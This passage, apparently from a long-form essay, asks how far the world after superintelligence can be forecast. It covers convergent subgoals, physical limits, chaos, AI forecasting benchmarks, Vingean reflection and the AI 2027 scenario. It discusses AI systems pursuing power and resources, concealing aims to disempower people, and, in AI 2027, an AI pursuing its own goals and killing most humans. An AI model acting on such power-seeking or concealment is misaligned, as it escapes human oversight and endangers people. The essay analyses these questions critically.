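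Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He argues that predictions based on these subgoals become more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to recognize what serves its goals. This is almost the reverse of Vinge's claim. However, we can use the subgoals to predict an agent's aims much better than its actions. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might gather resources by plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physical effects.

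Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge to deter rivals from harming it, or a final goal of keeping its promises so that they would trade with it. It might save memory by deleting part of a complicated goal that it never expected to need. Even intelligence can be a waste, as it is for a young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. A forecaster using convergent subgoals therefore has to know something about the agent's circumstances, particularly its rivals.

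If there are rivals, the track hypothesis no longer works as Bostrom stated it, because no single set of values decides the outcome. In 1998 he suspected that there might not be several independent agents in competition, but if there were, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. Omohundro gives a reason in his talk. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city it likes better. Starting in Memphis, it pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and has lost $30. Rivals will look for such inconsistencies and exploit them, so Omohundro expects advanced systems to remove them. Bostrom replies that an agent who rarely meets anyone willing to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent. Even if Omohundro is right, we learn only that the competitors will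 have consistent preferences, not whose preferences will win.

### A sphere growing through space

Bostrom's most definite forecast in 1998 was that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave his reasons in 2012. A mind that can build a probe that lands somewhere and makes more probes from local materials can reach a large part of the universe by building just one. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, or computers to work out how best to run it. A mind that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use any amount of resources to check that it had made 32.

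If the probes travelled at half the speed of light and lost no time at their stops, the sphere would have a radius of 50 light years a century after launch. Its volume grows with the cube of its age, so it would become eight times as large between years 100 and 200, but only 3 per cent larger between years 100 and 101. An economy that doubled every two weeks, as Hanson's preferred fit suggested for the next growth mode, would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. No civilization, whatever its goals, could add matter and energy at anything like that rate for long, so its use of resources could grow that fast only briefly.

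Bostrom's forecast applies most clearly to what he calls a *singleton*, a mind with no serious rivals. A civilization that started late might find that others had already taken everything within reach, and one whose probes took too many resources to build might not find the journey worthwhile. He expects the sphere to stop growing eventually, when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

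Astronomy offers a partial test. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of civilizations older than ours, if they exist. Vinge had suggested that they have become too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this because his forecast has such civilizations rebuilding whole galaxies, which would be hard to overlook. The lack of any sign fits his forecast only if no civilization close enough for us to notice has passed through a transition. We don't yet know whether any has, but if some have, they stayed at home or hid, and the forecast was wrong about them.

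### What a mind would find useful and what it would do

Recent critics of convergent subgoals mostly accept that survival and resources would be useful to many kinds of mind, but deny that this tells us much about how those minds would behave. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many aims, but that someone may sensibly not try to become one, because trying takes time and may fail. A machine whose only goal was to bring you some milk as soon as possible would be foolish to acquire a power station first.

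Defenders sometimes answer that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This applies to Bostrom's sphere, because a mind that loved an untouched night sky would have a reason not to launch a probe even if launching it used no resources.

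To see what follows from intelligence alone, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires. The model gives every way the world could turn out a random score for how much the mind would like it, with the scores independent of each other, and the mind chooses the act with the highest expected score. Between any two acts in a single decision, it is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, a slight bias appears. Suppose that one act has a certain outcome, another leads to either of two outcomes with equal chances, and a third leads to any of four. The expected score of the first act is one random number, while those of the others are averages of two and of four random numbers. Averages vary less, so they are less often the highest of the three. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mind chooses the three acts with probabilities of about

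38, 33 and 29 per cent,

which are also the figures in Gallow's own illustration. A forecaster who ignored the bias and gave each act 33 per cent would lose very little.

In decisions that come in stages, Gallow finds a second bias, towards options that leave more choices later. If one button gives a fixed prize and another gives a free choice among three different prizes, a mind that ranks the four prizes at random will prefer the second button three times in four. Gallow warns, though, that having more choices is not the same as surviving or holding power. The third bias is towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom and Omohundro had said. This helps the track hypothesis, which needs values that last. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

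As a forecast, this is weakened by the assumption that desires are random, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument. Companies train machines for particular jobs, and Gallow admits that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. If so, Gallow's percentages do not describe the machines that people will build. To predict what those machines will want, a forecaster must go back to studying the builders and their mistakes, as the track hypothesis recommends.

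Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may reject a useful means because it conflicts with one of them.

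The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, which rejected it on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that capable systems will not misread instructions so crudely. But a model's answer to a question about a plan is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do in the middle of a task. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. His distinction between the three claims does not depend on this test.

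Forecasters can predict a good deal without Thorstad's strongest claim. To predict that superhuman machines will use more energy than we do, they need only assume that the machines will pursue resources to a moderate degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a difficulty even for that kind of forecast. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent subgoal, but thinks it may have "limited predictive utility", because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Someone choosing between a fortune and a seat in parliament gains power either way, and which option gives more depends on what the power is for. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so it works better for the dominant mind that Vinge's argument assumes than for many rival agents.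 The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, had claimed only that convergent subgoals make a superintelligence "slightly more predictable", which still seems about right.

### Limits that bind every mind

Nielsen wanted to find out what cannot happen in the future. Even if superhuman minds will do anything the laws of physics allow, he argued, people still have to work out what those laws allow, and they have done so for technologies that nobody has built. He therefore objected to the common remark that this leaves nothing more worth saying.

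His first example is Einstein's special theory of relativity, under which anyone who could signal faster than light could also signal into the past. Suppose a spaceship leaves the Earth at 60 per cent of the speed of light, with equipment for sending instant messages. At that speed, each side calculates that the other's clock runs at 80 per cent of the normal rate. Ten years after the launch, the Earth sends a message. By the Earth's calculation, it arrives when the ship's clock reads 8 years, and the crew answer at once. But by the ship's calculation, the Earth's clock then reads only 80 per cent of 8, or 6.4 years, so the answer reaches the Earth 3.6 years before the original message is sent.

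Nobody has ever observed a signal travelling faster than light, and Nielsen thought it very likely that such signals are impossible. If they are, a mind on Earth would have to wait at least four years to learn of an event at the nearest star beyond the Sun. So we can predict, without knowing what such minds would think, that the distant parts of a civilization spread among the stars would have to make most of their own decisions, because no central mind could supervise them closely.

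Nielsen's second example dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination *a*·0 + *b*·1, where *a* and *b* are numbers. Quantum mechanics requires a machine to act on each part of a combination separately. If it turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, it must therefore turn the combination into

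*a*·00 + *b*·11.

But two real copies of the combination would be

(*a*·0 + *b*·1)(*a*·0 + *b*·1) = *a*²·00 + *ab*·01 + *ab*·10 + *b*²·11.

These can be equal only if *ab* = 0, which means the original was in state 0 or state 1. The proof uses facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may already know enough to discover other limits on future technology. This limit helps protect a secret key that two people share by sending each other quantum states. No spy, however intelligent, can copy the states and pass on the originals unchanged, though flaws in the equipment may still expose the key.

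His third example comes from computer science. An electronic circuit's output is easy to work out by following the signal through its parts. In the problem called Succinct Circuit Value, however, the solver gets only a short description from which the circuit could be generated, and a few thousand bits can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, parts. Kurzweil's civilization of 2099, with its 10⁶⁰ calculations per second, would need several trillion times the age of the universe to go through such a circuit part by part. Some circuits have shortcuts, but mathematicians have proved that no efficient method works for all of them on an ordinary computer. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers. That claim appears too strong, because nobody has yet proved even that a computer making random choices could not solve the problem efficiently, though few experts expect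 that it could.

Hardly anybody needs to know whether a superintelligence can solve Succinct Circuit Value, but many people would like to know whether it could break the codes that protect bank accounts. Most of those codes are secure only if certain other problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting" and that he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

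### Pinball and the weather

Some limits apply to foresight itself. AI Impacts works one out for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round posts. The posts have a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and stand at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player expected, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as the ball travels to the next post. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

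2*L*/*R* = 10/2 = 5.

After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 centimetres, enough to miss a post. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width.

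That seems to misjudge the principle, which restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For a steel ball of 80 grams it would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Correcting this changes the answer surprisingly little:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3 |
| 0.0001 millimetres | about 8 |
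| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | about 22 |

Predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Heat and the roughness of the posts would spoil the forecast long before the last row. So we can predict that a superintelligence will not foresee the hundredth bounce, even though we don't know how it would try.

Weather forecasts have the same problem. If errors double every day, and halving the initial errors means placing measuring instruments half as far apart in all three dimensions, each extra day of forecast takes eight times as many instruments. Ten extra days take about a billion (8¹⁰) times as many. Many meteorologists think the real limit is stricter, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest. Detailed forecasts may be impossible beyond about two weeks, no matter how many instruments we use.

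Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that people may still be far from the limits, in reply to writers who infer from such cases that intelligence beyond a certain point brings little benefit. The pinball figures support Sotala, since a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre foresees about three bounces of a possible 12 or more.

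People and machines can also achieve goals without predicting far ahead. According to AI Impacts, good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the posts, rather than calculating a long series of bounces. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. Similarly, even if superhuman minds could not foresee the weather on a day next year, they might still be able to plan an event for that day by changing the weather or holding the event indoors.

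### Waiting for the rest of the world

In More's view, Vinge had overlooked the limits set by slow processes outside the mind. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do still has to wait for experiments to finish, for factories to build things and for other people to agree. More cited computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades by 1998, but he saw productivity gains only in the last few of those years, after companies had reorganized their work around them. He expected superintelligences to join the existing economy and to work mostly at its pace.

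The size of this effect depends on how much of a job consists of thinking. Suppose that developing a medicine takes ten years, four of thought and six of laboratory work and trials. If the thinking takes no time at all, the medicine still takes six years. In general, if a fraction *p* of the time goes on thinking and a machine thinks *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

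1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

For *p* = 0.4 this can never exceed 1.7, however large *s* is. For *p* = 0.99 it can reach 100.

More's argument therefore allows some forecasts about the early period after the transition. Software and mathematics should change sooner than medicine, and medicine sooner than the housing stock. But 1 − *p* can change. A smarter researcher may design a shorter trial or find a way to do without one, and a mind with its own robots could act without waiting for a committee. More himself made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology come before superintelligence. The delays he described come from present institutions and methods, so they last only as long as the new minds have to rely on them.

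### Would the old rules still apply?

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky rejected nearly every basis for prediction. He argued that when we imagine life after the transition, we carry over unnoticed assumptions from evolution, the everyday behaviour of physical objects and the game theory of mortal beings, and that "none of these principles survive". Superintelligent design, he argued, would overrule whatever evolution had produced. A superintelligence would also turn the particles in a basketball into computers, because using so many of them to follow one simple curve through the air is wasteful. On game theory, he questioned whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources or even more than one agent. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who also took part in the discussion, had thought that game theory and physics might be the only guides left.

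Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who argues about life after the transition should be able to program the argument into a machine with no human assumptions. This is a good test. More's argument fails it wherever it relies on committees and companies. Nielsen's arguments pass because they rely on physical laws, and Yudkowsky was writing about basketballs, not the laws that govern their particles. A computer made from a former basketball still couldn't signal faster than light. The argument about the chess robot also does fairly well, since it assumes only a goal and an ability to see what serves it.

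Yudkowsky also made forecasts of this kind. In the same comment he expected the Earth and the Sun to become computing elements, which is a prediction about resources, and he called the transition a good thing because superintelligences would be better than us at working out what is good. Gallow quotes him in 2023 as saying that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances is that everyone on Earth will die. Both forecasts assume minds with enormous power over matter, but they differ because he had changed his view of what those minds would value.

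A more serious threat to the argument from limits is that physics is incomplete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years, because no known source of heat could have lasted that long. He made an exception for sources "now unknown to us". The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered at the time.

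His error came from relying on a list of known energy sources. The law that energy cannot come from nothing survived, in a form that counts mass as energy. This suggests trusting general prohibitions more than lists of what we know. Experiments have tested the rule that no signal travels faster than light for over a century, whereas a claim that no civilization could find more than a certain amount of energy depends on which sources we know about. Even prohibitions may have exceptions in conditions that nobody has tested, and a superintelligence would be better placed than we are to find them.

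### How much the two routes say about one question

According to the stronger forms of the unpredictability thesis, we can't answer even broad questions such as whether superhuman machines will use more energy than people do now. People currently use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much. From physics alone, we can predict only that the machines will use somewhere between nothing and at least 20 trillion times what we use. That forecast is very safe, but it doesn't answer the question because the range includes both less energy than we use and more.

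Convergent subgoals do give an answer, though a less secure one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to a dominant mind with cheap access to energy. In that case, the forecaster thinks it 90 per cent likely that energy use will exceed today's, and otherwise 60 per cent. The overall probability is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

If these probabilities are sound, the expected Brier score is 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17, better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers "50 per cent". A forecaster persuaded by Gallow and Tarsney might lower the 90 per cent to 70. The total would then fall to 0.66 and the expected score would rise to 0.22, which is still better than 0.25.

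Convergent subgoals help much less in predicting whether people will still be alive to use any of the energy. A mind that wants resources might treat us as an obstacle, or it might want the resources for our benefit. To predict which, a forecaster has to know its final goals, which requires judging who will build it and whether they can give it the values they intend.

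## Forecasters who improve along with what they forecast

The forecasts considered so far came mostly from people with present-day abilities. Vinge's argument depends on the assumption that forecasters' abilities stay the same. But forecasters may be much better by the time of the transition, either because they have learned from stronger machines or are machines themselves.

### A horizon that moves

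Lorrey illustrated his receding horizon with a chart, reproduced by Finney and colleagues, that plots advancement against time as a steep S-shaped curve. As observers climb the curve, each coming year brings more change, but they also see further up the curve, and in Lorrey's picture the two effects cancel out. Observers at every level call themselves human and reserve "superhuman" for whatever they have not reached yet. He expected civilizations at many levels to live side by side, some of them incomprehensible to others, and called this an extreme form of the generation gap.

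Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because the location of a horizon depends on the observer. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they had no useful model of where technical civilization was heading, but he expected groups of researchers to build increasingly accurate models of the whole system. On this view, whether the future can be predicted depends on who is predicting and with what tools.

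Those tools can improve without any change in the human brain. Sullivan had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies design and build such planes. He concluded that organizations, with the help of writing, money and law, already do things too complicated for any one mind.

Lorrey gave no reason why the two effects on his chart should cancel exactly. How many years ahead someone can see is the amount of change they can see through, divided by the amount of change per year. Take the change in a typical year today as one unit. A forecaster who can see through ten units can see ten years ahead. If forecasters later see through five times as much change, but the world changes a hundred times as fast, they can see

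(5 × 10)/100 = 0.5 years.

They would understand far more of the future than their predecessors and still have less warning of it.

A fivefold improvement is plausible. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues about *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But both groups were forecasting the same world, changing at the same pace. Nobody knows how much better forecasters will become, or how much faster the world will change.

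Vinge replied that humans might not be flexible enough for the coming change, and that those who went through it might not be the same people afterwards. He allowed that people with enhanced minds "might take it in stride". His doubt about identity came partly from computer networks, whose processes are constantly changing. If such processes had human intelligence, he thought, it would be hard to say who "we" were. Chislenko had addressed this problem in his own comment by proposing that people think of themselves as processes instead of fixed things.

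Whoever the improved forecasters turn out to be, an unenhanced person could use their predictions only by learning from them or having good reason to trust them.

### Learning from a stronger player

Go shows how well people can learn from a machine that has overtaken them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. In each position, the superhuman program KataGo chose a move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If the chance was 52 per cent after KataGo's move and 50 per cent after the human's, the human's move scored 98 out of 100.

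The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game on record. These novel moves improved by about 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves. Before the programs arrived, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same player at the same stage, but afterwards it was 0.09 points worse.

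Memorizing the openings that machines play most often would not explain all of the improvement. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. By move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so players could hardly have memorized what to do next, but their moves were still better than before as late as move 50.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it less likely that something else around 2017 caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also describes another study, by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than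 older ones.

People have not come close to catching up with the best Go programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached a Go rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the rating formula, a human trailing by 1,285 points should win about one game in 1,600. The exact figure means little, because people lose every game and only matches between programs can produce such a rating.

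The Go study measures how well people play. A chess experiment came closer to testing whether people can foresee what a stronger mind will do. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, uses and humans do not. They represented an idea as a direction in the space of the program's internal activity. To find one, they looked for the simplest direction that separated the activity along AlphaZero's preferred line of play from the activity along lines it rated as inferior.

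The researchers discarded 97.6 per cent of the directions they found because they could not teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could account for them just as well as AlphaZero's could. The program's knowledge overlapped heavily with ours. In one of the layers they searched, AlphaZero's games involved 8,269 independent directions and grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent.

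Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the new ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
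| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they raised their score from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later. A grandmaster described another plan based on the same idea as useful but "not natural".

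The experiment was small and had no comparison group. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Results improved for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The researchers had discarded any idea they could not teach to another program, so the experiment could not show whether AlphaZero has ideas that nobody can learn. It does show that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows by studying its games.

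In both games, though, the learning began after the stronger player had arrived. The professionals of 2015 had no AlphaGo to learn from, and their moves were about as good as those of 1950. Lorrey's argument is therefore of limited help in forecasting the transition, unless machines become superhuman at forecasting before they become superhuman at most other things.

### Machines that forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. The rest are generated automatically from databases of data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the best language model's by 0.017,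 or about a year of progress at the recent rate. It projects that, if the trend continues, language models will match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

People were still ahead of machines in early 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) found that its professional forecasters were more accurate than any AI system and projected that machines would pass them by mid-2027. On market questions that spring, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best machine had 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

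The gap had almost closed by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41 per cent of the time. The test therefore found no good evidence of a difference, but it did not show that the two were equally accurate. On market questions alone, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

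Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes that this amounts to parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the machines keep improving while the human figure comes from a single round of forecasts in 2024. People and machines have also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical correction for difficulty. One respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Something like this seems to have happened in March, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. By April, once more questions had been resolved, three had dropped back. The institute itself warns that the 2024 baseline is becoming less reliable, and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

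AI systems and people answered the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that ended on 5 September 2026. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

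Much of the machines' success comes from reading more than people can. The same forecaster writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. People can also use language models to gain this speed and breadth, as many of the top human forecasters already do.

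So the modeller has already changed since 1998, at least for questions that resolve within months. If the machines' scores keep improving, some of what people failed to foresee was knowable all along. If the scores level off however much computing power and data developers add, the remaining error may be close to a limit like the one on weather forecasts.

### What a score can check

A Brier score can expose a bad forecaster, but only over many questions. Suppose that certain events happen 70 per cent of the time. One forecaster always says 70 per cent and a slightly worse one always says 60. When an event happens, their scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster wins by 0.07. When it does not, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster loses by 0.13. The better forecaster's average advantage is

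0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

On single questions this advantage varies with a standard deviation of about 0.092. For it to stand out from chance by two standard errors, the number of independent questions must be about

(2 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 340.

A benchmark can collect that many answers in a reasonable time. But the transition would happen only once, and most questions about it would depend on the same few facts, so the answers would not be independent.

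Some forecasts also take too long to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, but nobody can score that forecast for years.

Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. People planning for the transition need answers to such questions because they want to know what difference their actions would make.

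Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so its victory predicts a recession without causing one. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, to test whether AI systems can distinguish what predicts an outcome from what causes it. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with real history.

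The ideal test of long-range forecasting would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to predict them. For example, a system that knew nothing of events after 1700 could try to forecast the industrial revolution, and researchers could score it at once. This would be a much better test than waiting, but humans made the decisions in every upheaval it could use. Success would show that the system can forecast beyond a large change, but not whether it can do so when the change is in who makes the decisions.

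### Trusting a successor

If people cannot check such forecasts, they might ask a machine they already trust to vouch for a better one. That machine, like the people, must then decide whether to rely on an agent more intelligent than itself, whose exact actions it cannot predict. Reasoning about such an agent to make that decision is called *Vingean reflection*. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers in AI theory, set out the difficulty in their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*.

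Suppose a machine called Parent is deciding whether to build a more capable machine called Child. If Parent could list everything Child would do and check each action, it would hardly need Child. So it has to rely on a general guarantee, for example that Child acts only after proving the action is safe. Parent must then be sure that anything Child proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic. If T can prove the statement "if T proves *S*, then *S* is true", then T can already prove *S* itself. So if Parent and Child both reason in T, Parent cannot establish that Child's proof of *S* would be trustworthy unless Parent could prove *S* without Child's help, which defeats the purpose of building Child.

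Parent can avoid the problem by reasoning in a stronger system, which adds to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a Child that uses T. But Child can fully trust only a successor that uses something weaker than T, so each generation must use a weaker system than the one before. If Parent starts with ten such assumptions, each added on top of the last, they run out after ten generations.

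Later work partly solved this problem by replacing proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, described a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns, in a precise sense, to trust its own later, better-informed judgments. The procedure needs far too much computation to be practical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

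Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor. It does not stop anyone from relying on evidence, as a patient relies on a surgeon's training and record. But a record brings back the difficulty with Brier scores, since the successor's record will consist of questions that somebody could check. Errors can also build up along a chain of successors. If each of ten handovers has a 5 per cent chance of letting through a forecaster that is unreliable on the questions that matter, and these chances are independent, the probability that all ten go well is

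0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A forecast from the end of such a chain could still be useful, but people would have to treat it as advice from a source that is probably sound, even if it was stated with near certainty.

### How far today's forecasts go

Most published forecasts about advanced AI are about when it will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. These forecasts cover the arrival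 of something that may fall short of superintelligence, and they do not describe the world afterwards.

Forecasters have a poor record even at predicting when AI advances will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer, for example, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. If the event happened, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and several years of misses may amount to a single mistake, since one underlying trend drives most AI results. Even so, it is a mistake about AI progress, on which forecasts of the transition depend.

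Vinge suggested in 1998 that people watch for symptoms of the transition instead of relying on a date. If programmers were still building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on failure. If the most powerful systems came to depend on non-deterministic methods closer to biology, the transition was probably on its way, and he thought that in ten or fifteen years such systems might be best described in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems get their abilities mainly from training, not from rules written by their developers. Vinge was roughly right about this, but he was predicting how the transition would come about, not what would follow it.

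The tests used to track AI progress can also become unreliable before the transition. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore can't be used to determine whether a new model's horizon is 20 hours or 60.

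That is a limit of the test, and METR's tasks do not become incomprehensible at 16 hours. A kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms tells us nothing mysterious about heavier objects. Testers can write longer tasks, though at a price. If they wanted 20 tasks that each take a month, or about 167 working hours, and had three people do each one to establish the human time, they would need

20 × 3 × 167 ≈ 10,000 hours,

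or about five years of one person's work. People would still understand the tasks and could judge the results. Incomprehensibility in Vinge's sense would begin only if people could no longer tell, even with help and plenty of time, whether a model had done what they asked.

Forecasts of the aftermath are rarer, and some that reach far enough ahead leave out the transition. The AI system that gave a 7 per cent chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040 explained that this would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If that acceleration came before 2040, the main reasons for its answer might no longer apply. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to assume rapid progress does not help, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out the consequences.

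*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, continues past the arrival of superintelligence. It follows a fictional company until the autumn of 2027, when a committee must decide what to do about an AI system that seems to be pursuing its own aims. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on, and in 2030 superintelligent machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and builds machines that obey the committee, and most people become rich while a few hold enormous power.

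AI 2027 compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, but describes its own subject as an even larger departure from past cases. Where possible, it relies on things expected to persist. For example, its estimate of how quickly factories could switch to making robots starts from how quickly American car factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War.

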